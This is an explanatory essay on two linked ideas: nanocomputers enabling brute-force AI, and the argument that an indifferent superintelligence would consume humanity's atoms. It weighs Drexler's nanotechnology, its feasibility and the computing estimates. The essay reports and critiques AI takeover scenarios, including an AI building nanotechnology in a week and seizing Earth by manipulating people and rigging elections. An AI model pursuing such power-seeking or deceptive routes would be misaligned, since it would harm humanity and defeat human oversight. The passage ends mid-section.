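# Brute-force AI through nanotechnology, and the argument that an indifferent AI would use our atoms

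## Where the two ideas come from

Around 2000, a small circle of writers on future technology began to worry that someone might build artificial intelligence by brute force. They expected molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building products by placing atoms or molecules exactly under program control, to yield computers vastly more powerful than silicon ones. They argued that a programmer with such a computer could build an intelligence without understanding intelligence, by having the computer try enormous numbers of candidate minds and keep whatever worked.

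Another argument from the same circle holds that a powerful AI would not have to be hostile to cause human extinction. If its goals took no account of people, it would treat human bodies, farmland and sunlight as matter and energy it could put to other uses, and people would die out as a side effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer at the centre of both arguments, later summarised this one in a sentence about atoms, which became much better known than anything he wrote about nanocomputers.

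Either of the two ideas could be true while the other is false. People often combine them into one story, in which nanotechnology makes computing cheap, cheap computing lets someone careless produce an AI, and the AI takes the planet apart.

### Some vocabulary

A *general AI* can do most kinds of intellectual work that people do, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. A *superintelligence* is far more capable than people at nearly all of that work. In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, the philosopher Prinzing treats them as stages, in which someone builds a general AI that passes the human level and then goes on to vastly outperform humans. The usual mechanism for the second stage is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns its own software and hardware, and the improved version does the same.

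An *optimiser* is a system that chooses actions by how well they bring about some target outcome. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was an optimiser within chess, since it picked moves by searching for winning positions. An optimiser need not have feelings or consciousness. An *indifferent optimiser* is one whose target gives human beings no weight, for or against.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses "Friendly", with a capital F, as a technical term for AI systems that are advanced enough to make real-world plans and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. The definition concerns behaviour and leaves the mechanism open, so copying human friendship instincts into a machine would be only one conceivable way to meet it. *Unfriendly AI* therefore includes machines that are indifferent to humans as well as the murderous robots of films. Recent writers mostly use "misaligned"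 instead of "Unfriendly".

A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s is the number a machine does each second. Yudkowsky estimated that a single chip in March 2001 did around a billion operations per second, and mentioned that IBM was planning a machine for 2005 that would do a million times as many. A *nanocomputer*, with working parts the size of molecules, would do far more operations per joule of energy than any silicon chip. These writers cared most about how many brains' worth of computing one person might come to own.

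### The setting

The nanotechnology idea starts with K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), a popular book with a foreword by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Drexler imagined assemblers, tiny machines that build objects atom by atom, and a chip the size of a sugar cube that holds the Library of Congress. AI also had a fairly helpful role in the book. According to the Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI*, Drexler expected automated design systems to make nanosystems too complex for any human to design. Drexler chaired the institute, and people at its meetings had asked since the first conference whether nanotechnology or AI would come first.

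Enthusiasts for nanotechnology and machine intelligence did much of their arguing about the dangers of both on the Extropians' email list. The Extropians were a movement, mostly of the 1990s, that looked to technology to lift the limits on human bodies and lifespans. Yudkowsky signed his messages there as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that wanted advanced AI to be Friendly and that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The nanotechnology and AI circles overlapped a good deal, and *Creating Friendly AI* carries an endorsement from Drexler on its opening pages.

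The worry reached a much larger public in April 2000, when *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* by Joy (2000), the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Until the previous year, Joy had thought that chips would stop improving at the old pace around 2010. Progress in molecular electronics, where single molecules replace transistors, had changed his mind, and he now expected that by 2030 machines would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought that would be enough to build the intelligent robots that the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted.

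Both ideas partly appear in that essay. It describes cheap molecular computing, and it quotes a passage from Moravec's book *Robot* in which robotic industries compete among themselves for "matter, energy, and space" and push the price of these beyond what humans could pay. Moravec was describing a market, though, and he thought that taxes on robot labour might keep people in comfort for a long while. Joy instead feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could all produce things that copy themselves, and that small groups would need only knowledge to use these technologies, not large facilities or rare materials.

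### From a mailing list to Oxford University Press

Nine months later Yudkowsky dropped the knowledge as well. In *Re: Paradox*, a message to the Extropians list on 13 January, Yudkowsky (2001) answered John Marlow. Marlow thought nanotechnology was the biggest risk in sight, but he favoured developing it because he thought its advantages were nearly limitless. He did not want an AI smarter than people at all, because he thought it offered "only certain disaster".

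Yudkowsky answered that nobody could have nanotechnology and keep out AI. He wrote that enough networked computing power to create an AI already existed, so stopping progress would not prevent one; the world would have to go backwards and stay there forever. Nanotechnology would make matters worse by providing computers with thousands or millions of times the power of a human brain. Creating an AI would then take no subtlety or wisdom, because "anyone with a nanocomputer can just brute-force it."

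Yudkowsky's post does not describe a method, and it gives no figure beyond the loose multiple of a brain. He believed that the computers of 2001 might already be enough for a sufficiently brilliant builder, and that nanocomputers would let everyone else build an AI too. In the same message he called AI much less risky than nanotechnology, which he expected to end in a short war, and added that he thought he knew how to build a Friendly AI. He presented brute force as a reason for careful people to hurry and build AI first, not as a reason to avoid AI.

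*Creating Friendly AI*, which Yudkowsky released in June of that year, has a fuller version. He asks the reader to picture a line that represents the intelligence a researcher needs to create AI. The line starts far above the human level and sinks slowly as computers improve. Below it are peaks that represent the best current projects, and AI arrives when the line touches the tallest peak. He writes that any good hacker might manage it with vast computing power, and that somebody might create an AI by accident with one machine a thousand times as powerful as a brain, or a global network a million times as powerful. He also names a technique called directed evolution, in which programmers breed and select programs instead of designing them.

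The idea about resources appears about two hundred pages earlier in the same book, and Yudkowsky does not connect the two ideas. He imagines a sceptic who objects that an AI told to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, might turn the whole Solar System into computing hardware and exterminate humanity along the way. He replies that everyone who hears the story can tell at once that this is unfriendly, so an AI that fully shared the understanding behind that judgement might not need clumsy safeguards against such behaviour.

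By 2004, brute-force AI was being treated as a danger in its own right. In June of that year, *More Dangers from Molecular Nanotechnology* (Anissimov, 2004) supplemented a list of risks kept by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a nanotechnology policy group. The strange mix of additions includes microbes supercharged with nanodevices, factories that mass-produce people, volcanoes set off by careless mining, and the ruin of many religions once engineers can reproduce Biblical miracles. Near the end, Anissimov describes AI designers using cheap nanocomputing to brute-force a superintelligence "that eliminates humanity as a side effect of accomplishing its goals."

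Anissimov argued that AI researchers in the 1970s could not have succeeded even in principle, because their computers were on a par with an insect's brain. He expected even a primitive nanocomputer to fit more than a human brain's worth of computing power in his shirt pocket. Designers would use that power to search large spaces of possible AI designs. He called this search "inherently unguided" and thought it likely to produce an AI without the complex goal structure that benevolence requires. If that AI had robots, or the means to make them, it could improve its own hardware and software at machine speed and would quickly threaten humanity's existence.

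Anissimov gives a reason why an AI found by blind search would lack human values, but no reason why an AI without human values would kill everyone. He only calls it a "side effect". A few entries higher on the same list, he points out that forests are rich in carbon and energy, so an impatient nation might use them as feedstock. He never applies this reasoning to people, whom an indifferent AI could use in the same way.

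Yudkowsky (2008) did reverse it, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. The chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press, and it gave both ideas a respectable academic publication. A draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006), is dated 31 August.

In the paper's ninth section, Yudkowsky imagines a very fast AI that works out how proteins fold, has simple protein machinery made to order, and uses it to reach molecular nanotechnology in about a week. The AI could then rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, which would kill people unless it chose the arrangement with some regard for them. Yudkowsky writes that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else."

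He discusses nanocomputers three sections later, where he asks in what order technologies should arrive. He argues that huge nanocomputers would make AI easier to build without making Friendliness any easier, so he would greatly prefer to have Friendly AI first. He had argued for the same order in 2001, in his reply to Marlow.

The 2008 chapter contains both arguments, but Yudkowsky does not connect them. The AI that would use our atoms could run on any hardware, and he does not say what an AI built with a nanocomputer would do. A June 2009 blog post, *This. Is. Sewious*, does connect them. The blogger, who had apparently not thought much about the subject before, quotes, without naming the source, someone's fear that people with nanocomputers would "brute-force AI without knowing what they are doing" and create a self-improving, "human-indifferent" superintelligence.

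### Nanotechnology as source and as tool

The combined story is hard to assess partly because nanotechnology plays two different roles in it. In the brute-force argument, human engineers develop nanotechnology first, then use it to build nanocomputers with enough computing power to produce an AI. In the story of the week-long dash, the AI already exists, perhaps on ordinary chips, and invents nanotechnology because it needs a fast way to act on the physical world.

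The physical requirements differ too. As a source of AI, nanotechnology has to mass-produce reliable computers, which it could do in a sealed factory with purified feedstock after decades of human engineering. As an AI's tool, it has to be something the AI can develop quickly with existing laboratory equipment, and it has to work outdoors on whatever matter is there. Someone who shows that the second is hopeless has not shown much about the first. For example, *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay by a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, addresses nanotechnology as a tool. It examines the belief, which its author finds among people worried about human extinction, that an AI bent on destroying humanity would invent molecular nanotechnology to do it. That AI is malevolent, which the indifference argument does not require. Whether nanocomputers would be useful for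 finding minds is a separate question.

Yudkowsky recognized that nanotechnology was replaceable both as a source of computing power for building AI and as a tool for an AI to use. He thought any technology that increases computing power makes AI easier to build, so faster silicon would have the same effect to a lesser degree. In 2001 he sketched how an AI could reach nanotechnology through protein folding, but then remarked that such material abilities were "probably not truly necessary", since an intelligence beyond the human level would be enormously powerful without them. In the 2008 chapter, he likewise wrote of nanotechnology "or other rapid infrastructure".

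### Each argument on its own

If brute-force search worked, someone would own a general AI that nobody understands. That would be alarming, but concluding that the AI would use people for their atoms requires further premises about its goals and its power, which the brute-force argument does not supply. The AI might do as its owner asks. It might also lack coherent goals, which would make it a poor optimiser. Anissimov himself doubted that the product of such a search would be recognisably "benevolent or even coherent".

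The indifference argument can also be made without brute force. The best evidence is a Singularity Institute paper by Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, whose section "Indifference, Not Malice" never mentions nanotechnology. They argue that humans need scarce resources to survive and that AIs may have other uses for those resources. A superintelligence with access to data networks and autonomous robots, they write, might harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. If it found a use for that energy that furthered its goals better than supporting human life, people would probably not survive.

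On the opening page of the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and his colleagues write that they suspect AI is "primarily a software problem that will require new insight", and not one that faster hardware will solve. This is close to the opposite of the claim about nanocomputers, which Yudkowsky made in his 2001 post. The two claims are strictly compatible, because the paper is about the steady improvement of ordinary chips and the post is about machines with up to millions of times the power of a brain. But Yudkowsky and his colleagues evidently felt that they could play down hardware without weakening the argument about indifference.

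Later restatements give even less detail. Yudkowsky put the point in economic terms when he challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which step of the argument he denied. As Caplan (2016) quotes him, a machine devoted to making paperclips does not hate you, but leaving you alive has an opportunity cost because you contain atoms that could become paperclips. Caplan readily agreed that AIs are "not automatically nice", but found the rest of the argument's first step too full of jargon to judge. The journalist Tom Chivers took the title of his book *The AI Does Not Hate You* from the 2008 sentence. Aaronson, in *Book Review*, illustrates the idea with woolly mammoths and moas, which humans wiped out, without nanotechnology, as a byproduct of pursuing other things.

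The complaint that people will build minds they do not understand has a similar history. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute begins his case against building superhuman AI by saying that today's systems are "grown rather than crafted", a bit like organisms. He is talking about the methods AI companies now use on silicon.

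## Molecular nanotechnology: what was proposed and how far it has come

A chemist usually makes a molecule by dissolving the ingredients, setting the temperature and waiting for them to collide, with no control over the individual collisions. In molecular nanotechnology, a tiny arm or conveyor would instead hold a reactive molecule, carry it to a chosen spot on the workpiece and press it there until a bond formed. This is called *mechanosynthesis*, and both Drexler's factories and his nanocomputers depend on it.

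### Building with positioned molecules

Cells already do something similar. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins amino acids in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, proposed starting with proteins. He argued that engineers who learned to design them could build molecular machinery that puts reactive groups in place with atomic precision, and he already had computers in mind as one of the products. Engineers would then use these first protein tools to make better ones from tougher materials. He worked out the engineering in detail in his MIT doctoral thesis, which Minsky supervised (Drexler, 1991, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*), and a year later in the book *Nanosystems*.

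The materials have to be stiff because heat makes every part jiggle, and an arm that jiggles by more than the distance between atoms will put its cargo in the wrong place. The size of the jiggle is roughly the square root of kT/s, where s is the arm's stiffness, T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of ten newtons per metre jiggles by about 0.02 nanometres, which is accurate enough because neighbouring atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart. An arm a hundred times softer jiggles ten times as far, about 0.2 nanometres, which is too much. Drexler therefore wanted his mature machines to be made of diamond or something close to it.

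Even an accurately positioned tool has to release the atoms it carries. David Mann, working with Robert Freitas, Ralph Merkle and another colleague, simulated a step in which a tool places two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool is a small carbon cage with two germanium atoms at its tip, which hold the carbon pair. When the tool comes down, the pair also bonds to the surface. This should happen easily, because it lowers the energy by about 3 electronvolts (an electronvolt is some forty times the typical thermal energy of an atom at room temperature). Pulling the tool away takes about 5 electronvolts, which a machine could supply by force, but the pair reaches a lower energy by leaving with the tool than by staying on the surface. In the simulations, the germanium tool failed to deposit its carbon four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. In a later, more elaborate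 simulation, the germanium tool succeeded reliably. The calculations also suggested that two loaded tools would fuse if they touched, so a factory would have to keep them apart.

In his popular writing in the 1980s, Drexler described assemblers that would do this sort of work while moving about freely, and he wrote that they could build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist. He has since softened his position a little, or at least clarified it. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a brief investigation by Open Philanthropy (since renamed), quotes him describing the picture of building "atom by atom" as a technically inaccurate popularisation. He also told the foundation that his proposal does not include a universal assembler that could make any possible object.

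### Copying, and the arithmetic of doubling

Assemblers could be cheap because they could make more assemblers. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* compares them to potatoes, which contain tens of thousands of genes and proteins but cost less than a dollar a pound because a potato can make more potatoes given soil, water, air and sunlight.

If each machine builds one copy of itself per round, there are 2^n machines after n rounds. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, estimates that the smallest mechanical computer able to steer an assembler would contain about 70 million atoms. If the whole assembler weighs twice as much as its computer, or around 3 × 10^-18 kilograms, it would take 58 doublings to get from one assembler to a kilogram of them. Drexler's list of capabilities in *Nanosystems* includes a production system that doubles itself in under 10^4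 seconds, a little less than three hours. At that rate, the first kilogram takes just under a week, and the first tonne takes about 28 hours more.

This arithmetic is correct, but little follows from it alone. The bacterium *E. coli* can double in twenty minutes, and at that rate the descendants of a single cell would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they didn't run out of food. A commenter in *For FAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, recalls a physics professor's remark that "we already have grey goo. It's called bacteria." *Grey goo* is slang for self-copying nanomachines that have got out of control. Another commenter answered that industrial machinery which copied itself no faster than bacteria, but ran on electricity and processed common elements, could still take a planet apart in a few decades, much as a mine or a construction site operates. Both remarks seem right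 to me about copying speed, since bacteria already double quickly. The designed machines would also be able to use power and raw materials that bacteria cannot, and somebody would have to build the supply lines.

Drexler's later designs replace the swarm of free-moving assemblers with the *nanofactory*, a sealed machine about the size of a desktop appliance. As Open Philanthropy describes his plan, purified feedstock molecules go in, and fixed arrays of tiny devices with motors and gearboxes bind them and guide them into place. Finished objects come out, as from a 3D printer. Such a factory could build another factory, but it could not spread through a forest and consume it. Anissimov cites a list by Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, in which true grey goo needs five abilities: mobility, a shell, control, metabolism and fabrication. Bacteria have all five, but a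 nanofactory that is fixed in place and runs on purified chemicals lacks at least mobility and has little of the metabolism.

Drexler's target is a factory that builds a one-kilogram object in under 10^4 seconds. A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10^25 atoms, so the factory must place 5 × 10^21 of them every second. At Drexler's rate of a million operations per second per device, and one atom per operation, the factory needs 5 × 10^15 devices working at once. It must then join their products into larger blocks, and the blocks into an object. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* addresses this problem because earlier proposals for combining many small fabricators had too little detail to estimate how practical they were.

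### A computer with moving parts

The computer in *Nanosystems* is mechanical, like Charles Babbage's engines. It computes with sliding rods about a nanometre wide, each with knobs along its length. Where two rods cross, the position of one determines whether its knob blocks the other. With suitable knobs, the rods form a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. NAND gates are enough to build any logic circuit.

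According to Freitas, Drexler's benchmark machine would have a million gates and ten thousand one-bit registers, fit in a cube 400 nanometres on a side, do about 10^9 operations a second and draw about 60 billionths of a watt.

These figures are fairly consistent with each other. A gate occupies 16 cubic nanometres and a register 40, so the gates and registers together fill about a quarter of the cube, leaving the rest for the drive system, the flywheel and the housing. A mechanical signal travels through the cube at roughly diamond's speed of sound, 10^4 metres a second, and crosses it in 40 trillionths of a second. The rods therefore have time to move several times within a cycle of one billionth of a second.

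We can check the energy against the *Landauer limit*, the least heat that erasing a bit can release, named after the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, which lowers the entropy of the memory, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy in the form of heat. The limit is kT ln 2, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. In Drexler's register, the bit is the position of a ball in a small chamber. To erase it, the machine lowers a barrier so that the ball can move between both halves, then pushes it back into one half with a spring, and the work of pushing becomes heat.

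Each gate releases about 0.013 × 10^-21 joules per cycle, or 0.003 kT, which is far below the Landauer limit. This breaks no law of physics, because the limit applies to erasing information and a gate need not erase any. Freitas explains that after the result has gone into a register, the rods can slide back in an orderly sequence, which returns most of the energy to the drive system. A million gates at a billion cycles a second then give off 13 billionths of a watt. Ten thousand registers, each erasing a bit every cycle at the Landauer limit, give off another 29 billionths, for a sum of 42. The remaining 18 billionths in Drexler's total can cover the drive and other losses.

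So the design does about 1.7 × 10^16 operations per joule. Anissimov expected 10^17 operations a second on ten watts, or 10^16 per joule, which is about the same. The table compares these with two silicon machines. The first is Nvidia's B200, an AI chip from 2024, which does about 2 × 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second on a kilowatt. The second is a 1998 desktop computer. Its speed of 10^8 operations a second is Freitas's figure, and its power use of a hundred watts is an assumption.

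| Machine | Operations per joule |
|---|---|
| Desktop computer, 1998 | about 10^6 |
| Nvidia B200, 2024 | about 2 × 10^12 |
| Pocket nanocomputer in Anissimov | 10^16 |
| Drexler's rod-logic computer, from the figures in Freitas | about 1.7 × 10^16 |
| Landauer limit at room temperature | about 3.5 × 10^20 bit erasures |

The rows define an operation somewhat differently. For the rod computer, it is an instruction on a small general-purpose processor, while for the B200 it is a low-precision arithmetic operation on a chip that does little else. A rod-logic machine specialised for the same arithmetic might perform considerably better. In the last row, an operation is the erasure of a single bit, and any useful operation on ordinary hardware involves many such erasures.

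Still, the table shows how much silicon has improved. When Freitas wrote, Drexler's proposed machine would have been around ten billion times better than a desktop computer. Its advantage over a 2024 AI chip is between five and ten thousand times, which is still enormous and would matter a great deal for a data centre's electricity bill. But conventional engineering has closed more than half the gap, measured in powers of ten, without positioning individual molecules.

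Anissimov's claim about his shirt pocket holds up on size. A hundred million of Drexler's computers would do 10^17 operations a second on six watts and fit into a cube a fifth of a millimetre wide. But Anissimov wrote that "even primitive nanocomputing" would be enough, and his energy figure requires a machine about as good as Drexler's full design. A primitive mechanical computer would be much less powerful. Freitas sketches one about as complex as the pocket-calculator chip of 1971, with 2,000 gates and a clock that ticks a thousand times a second. It processes only about 10^5 bits a second.

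Cooling also limits how densely the computers can be packed. A cubic centimetre packed solid with the benchmark machines would give off about a million watts. Drexler's proposed cooling system, in which a refrigerant flows through branching pipes at near the speed of sound, would remove about a tenth of that. Running at full speed, the computers could therefore fill only about a tenth of the space, which would still give more than 10^21 operations a second.

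The energy figures may be too optimistic. One critic found that the rods would need friction so close to the quantum-mechanical minimum that the true figure might be worse by a factor of a hundred or more. If the gates gave off a hundred times as much heat, the machine would do about 7 × 10^14 operations per joule, a few hundred times better than the B200. Mechanical parts are also slow, because rods have to move whole atoms while electronic devices move only electrons. Freitas expects molecular electronics to switch a thousand to ten thousand times faster, though he lists ease of modelling as an advantage of mechanical designs. Drexler offered rod logic as something he could analyse with known physics, and a better nanocomputer might use a very different design.

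### The argument over whether it can work

The best-known criticism came from Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called buckyballs. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that a chemical reaction involves about a dozen atoms around the site, all of which affect one another. An assembler would need a finger to control each atom, and because the fingers would also be made of atoms, there would not be room for them all. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom that bonds to the manipulator might not come off.

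Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes guide reactions very precisely without holding each atom separately. They bring the right molecules together in the right orientation, and the molecules then react by ordinary chemistry. When the two men debated in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley accepted the comparison but pointed out that enzymes work in water, so a factory that relied on them could make the sort of thing that living creatures make, but not steel or silicon chips. Drexler replied that his machines would position molecules mechanically in a dry environment, without enzymes. Smalley thought that this would again require the fingers.

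Drexler won the first part of this exchange, because ribosomes are a good answer to the claim that guided chemistry needs a finger per atom. The dispute about dry chemistry is harder to judge. Smalley's stickiness is a valid concern, since Mann and his colleagues ran into roughly that problem when their simulated tool carried its carbon pair away again. But that shows stickiness in only one reaction, and nobody has proved that it would rule out all the others.

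Richard Jones, a physicist then at Sheffield, made a different objection. He accepts that molecular machines are possible, because cells are full of them, but thinks Drexler borrowed too much from mechanical engineering. At the scale of a few nanometres, everything shakes and surfaces stick to each other. Cells use both effects, with floppy molecules that change shape and assemble themselves, but they would interfere with rigid gears. A biologist in *For FAI* makes a similar point. Living things build from a few dozen standard units, tolerate errors at every step (the biologist estimates that about a tenth of our large proteins have a misplaced amino acid) and spend a great deal of energy on repair.

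Another commenter replied that a jet does not resemble a bird. Engineers do not have to start from molecules in water and proceed by small improvements, as evolution did. The biologist partly agreed but noted that the jet depends on petroleum and a large industrial base. Artificial molecular systems might similarly outperform biology by using outside power and parts that they could not make for themselves. Such systems would be useful, but rather far from an assembler that can copy itself anywhere.

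The US National Research Council reviewed the subject in 2006, at the request of Congress, in four pages of a longer report on American nanotechnology. According to Open Philanthropy, the reviewers identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations. But they declined to rely on them, writing that the speeds, error rates and efficiencies such systems might reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding experiments that could connect the theory to something measurable. Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. However, its discussion was very short and seems to be about the roaming assemblers of 1986 more than the nanofactory.

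In 2015, Open Philanthropy interviewed several of the people involved and found no scientific consensus on whether molecular nanotechnology was feasible. Most of them thought that some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle, but they disagreed about which form. Philip Moriarty, a Nottingham physicist who manipulates individual atoms, thought it would work only for a limited range of materials. This may not contradict Drexler, who also discusses a limited range. Jones doubted that anyone could get from soft, biological machines to hard, diamond-like ones, but acknowledged that he could not rule it out on specific technical grounds. Drexler and Phoenix said that a technology powerful enough to change society might take only a decade, given substantial money and agreement on the route. More than a decade has now passed, but neither condition has been met, so their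 forecast has not been tested.

Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and reported that Drexler had been giving 2015 as a rough figure. Both dates have passed without it. Supporters can fairly say that the work never had serious funding. The United States launched a multi-billion-dollar National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001, but in a later edition of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler complains that it only looked from a distance like a programme to realise his vision. Most of what is now called nanotechnology is materials science. The lack of money explains why few people tried, but it isn't evidence that they would have succeeded.

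### What laboratories have managed

Researchers can move individual atoms. Around 1990 a team at IBM spelled the company's initials in xenon atoms using a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that brings a very sharp tip close enough to a surface to sense single atoms. In 2003 another team moved chosen silicon atoms on a silicon surface by mechanical force alone.

Work on diamond has gone much worse. In the early 2000s Freitas and Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, use it to build complex structures, run the process in parallel and have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Nearly everyone in the group worked on theory. The exception was Moriarty, who began as a critic and joined after corresponding with Freitas. His team started on diamond in 2008, spent ten months on it and got a few blurry images of the surface.

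The group failed mostly because of problems with the probe's tip. On silicon, an experimenter can restore a blunt tip by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the experimenter has to move the tip to a metal sample for repair and back, over and over. Diamond surfaces are also difficult to prepare. Without a clear image, nobody can tell whether a pair of carbon atoms has landed where it should. The group moved to silicon and made a mechanically operated atomic switch, which was a real achievement, but the wider collaboration faded out in the early 2010s without placing the carbon pairs on diamond. Moriarty said in 2023 that no one had yet used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

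Scanning probes have found a use in computing, though not the one Drexler had in mind. In 2025 the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing reported an eleven-qubit quantum processor built around phosphorus atoms in silicon. Its engineers use a microscope tip to strip hydrogen from chosen sites on the surface, and a phosphorus-bearing gas then reacts at those sites. This method positions the phosphorus extremely precisely, but the tip only marks the sites, and it does so one at a time, whereas a nanofactory would need its five thousand trillion devices to work in parallel.

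The soft route looks more promising. Chemists have built molecular lifts and muscles, work that earned the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A British team made a molecular arm that uses changes in acidity to pick up a cargo molecule, swing it across and put it down. In *DNA origami*, researchers design strands of DNA that fold themselves into boxes, flasks and other shapes, and one group used a DNA device to attack tumours in mice.

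Protein design has advanced the most. In 1981 Drexler proposed it as the first step towards everything else, and people can now do it. Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for computational protein design, and half to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's folded shape. In 2025 Baker's group reported enzymes, designed from scratch, that carry out a multi-step reaction with some efficiency. This is impressive progress towards Drexler's first generation of tools, but it has not yet led to the second. As a next step, Drexler suggests a printer that works in solution and builds with biological molecules. He expects its parts to be accurate only to about a nanometre, because they are not stiff enough to position small molecules, and nobody has shown how to get from such a printer to building with diamond.

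### Could a superintelligence do it in a week?

Humans may be slow at developing molecular nanotechnology. The AI in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter develops it in about a week because it thinks much faster than people. He offered the week as an illustration of how fast this might happen. It is unclear whether slow thinking has held the field back.

The AI in Yudkowsky's scenario begins by working out how proteins fold. In 2020 AlphaFold, which runs on silicon chips and is not a general AI, largely solved the problem of predicting the folded shape of natural proteins. Several years later, no one has built a nanofactory. This suggests that protein folding was less of a bottleneck than it looked in 2008. It does not refute Yudkowsky, since predicting shapes is easier than designing machines, and the people who used AlphaFold were not superintelligent and mostly wanted to cure diseases.

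The computational physicist who examined the nanobot scenario in 2023 argued that the bottleneck is experiment. The equations that govern electrons can be solved exactly only for tiny systems, so chemists use approximations, which have to be checked against reality. A good simulation can take a supercomputer days or weeks. Laboratory work is slow too, because somebody has to order parts, prepare samples and find out what went wrong last time. A program that learns Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute, but no laboratory can test diamond samples at a comparable rate. The theorists had not foreseen Moriarty's trouble with his tips, and it is hard to see how they could have deduced it from first principles. The physicist guessed that nanofactories were at least sixty years away at the current pace, if they ever came.

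Suppose, generously, that thinking takes up nine-tenths of the sixty years and that an AI reduces it to nothing. Six years of bench work remain. For eliminating the thinking to bring the programme down to a week, bench work would have to make up only about one part in three thousand of the sixty years. Better thinking would also cut the number of experiments, and an AI could run many at once, so the programme might take much less than six years. But to reach a week, these savings would have to be very large, and a good part of them depends on laboratories that do not yet exist.

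Most defenders of fast nanotechnology now propose longer timescales. One of them, in an argument with the physicist, asked people to imagine a million superintelligences with a cooperative nation and a few years to spend. He guessed that there was about a 50 per cent chance of some very powerful nanofactory-like technology, and around a 5 per cent chance that it would use diamond. He thought that humans could do the AI's physical work and that an automated laboratory might take a year or two to build. The physicist replied that an AI relying on human technicians would move at their pace, and that if it wanted robots instead, humans would have to build them first. An AI that already commands an obedient nation also has less need of nanotechnology to gain power.

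They also disagreed about how to reason from ignorance. The defender pointed out that a sceptic in 1600 would have dismissed flying machines because no craftsman of the time could build one. The physicist answered that a sceptic who said in 1600 that they were at least a century away would have been right. This exchange seems a fair summary of the evidence. No known law prevents some form of molecular manufacturing, and a vastly greater research effort than ours might well achieve it. The claim that it could be done in a week is far stronger, because the first designs would have to work nearly at once in a field where experienced people spent ten months failing to get a clear picture.

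Yudkowsky's defenders also answer that the week does not matter. The materials scientist who opened *For FAI* readily believed that an AI smarter than people could take control of the Earth, but expected it to use familiar methods such as manipulating people, rigging elections and making friends. This writer thought nanotechnology was a needless assumption that made the whole case sound like science fiction. A commenter agreed, and had always read Yudkowsky as saying that the AI would find some powerful technology, with nanotechnology as one example out of a dozen.

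This reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks that disproving nanobots disproves the danger, but the danger changes if an AI has to use other routes. Elections take months, and factories take years and need workers, so an AI that acted through them would give people more time to notice and would depend on people for longer. Listing a dozen routes also strengthens the argument only if the routes are plausible, and each needs the same scrutiny that nanotechnology has had.

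## What "brute force" means, and how much computing it would take

Someone who owned one of Drexler's computers would still have to choose a program to run on it. Anissimov wrote about searching through possible AI designs, and Yudkowsky mentioned breeding computer programs, but they gave numbers only for the size of the computer, not the length of the search.

In computer science, brute force usually means trying every possibility until one works, like a thief trying every combination on a lock. These writers used the phrase more loosely, for any method that turns computing power into a general AI without a theory of how intelligence works. At least four methods fit that description: trying every program, rerunning evolution, simulating a scanned brain, and training a large neural network. They require vastly different amounts of computing power, and all of them require something else as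 well.

### Trying every program

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a way to solve any problem whose answers a computer can check. The computer runs all possible programs side by side and gives shorter ones more time, with a program n bits long getting about 2^-n of the total. If some n-bit program solves the problem in t steps, the search finds the answer within about 2^n × t steps. Marcus Hutter's AIXItl, from 2000, extends the idea to an agent that acts in a world and receives rewards. Before each action, it runs every program up to l bits long for at most t steps, which takes about 2^l × t steps in all. It then follows the program with the highest provable reward. Hutter proved that, in a certain formal sense, no agent within the same limits on length and time does better.

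The exponential factor rules out both methods as ways to find a mind. Anissimov described a shirt-pocket nanocomputer that performs 10^17 operations a second and a building-sized one that performs 10^27. Even if they could test a program in a single operation, which is a very generous assumption, the pocket computer could only try every program up to 80 bits long in a year, or ten characters of text. The building-sized one, with ten billion times as much computing power, could get to 113 bits, or fourteen characters.

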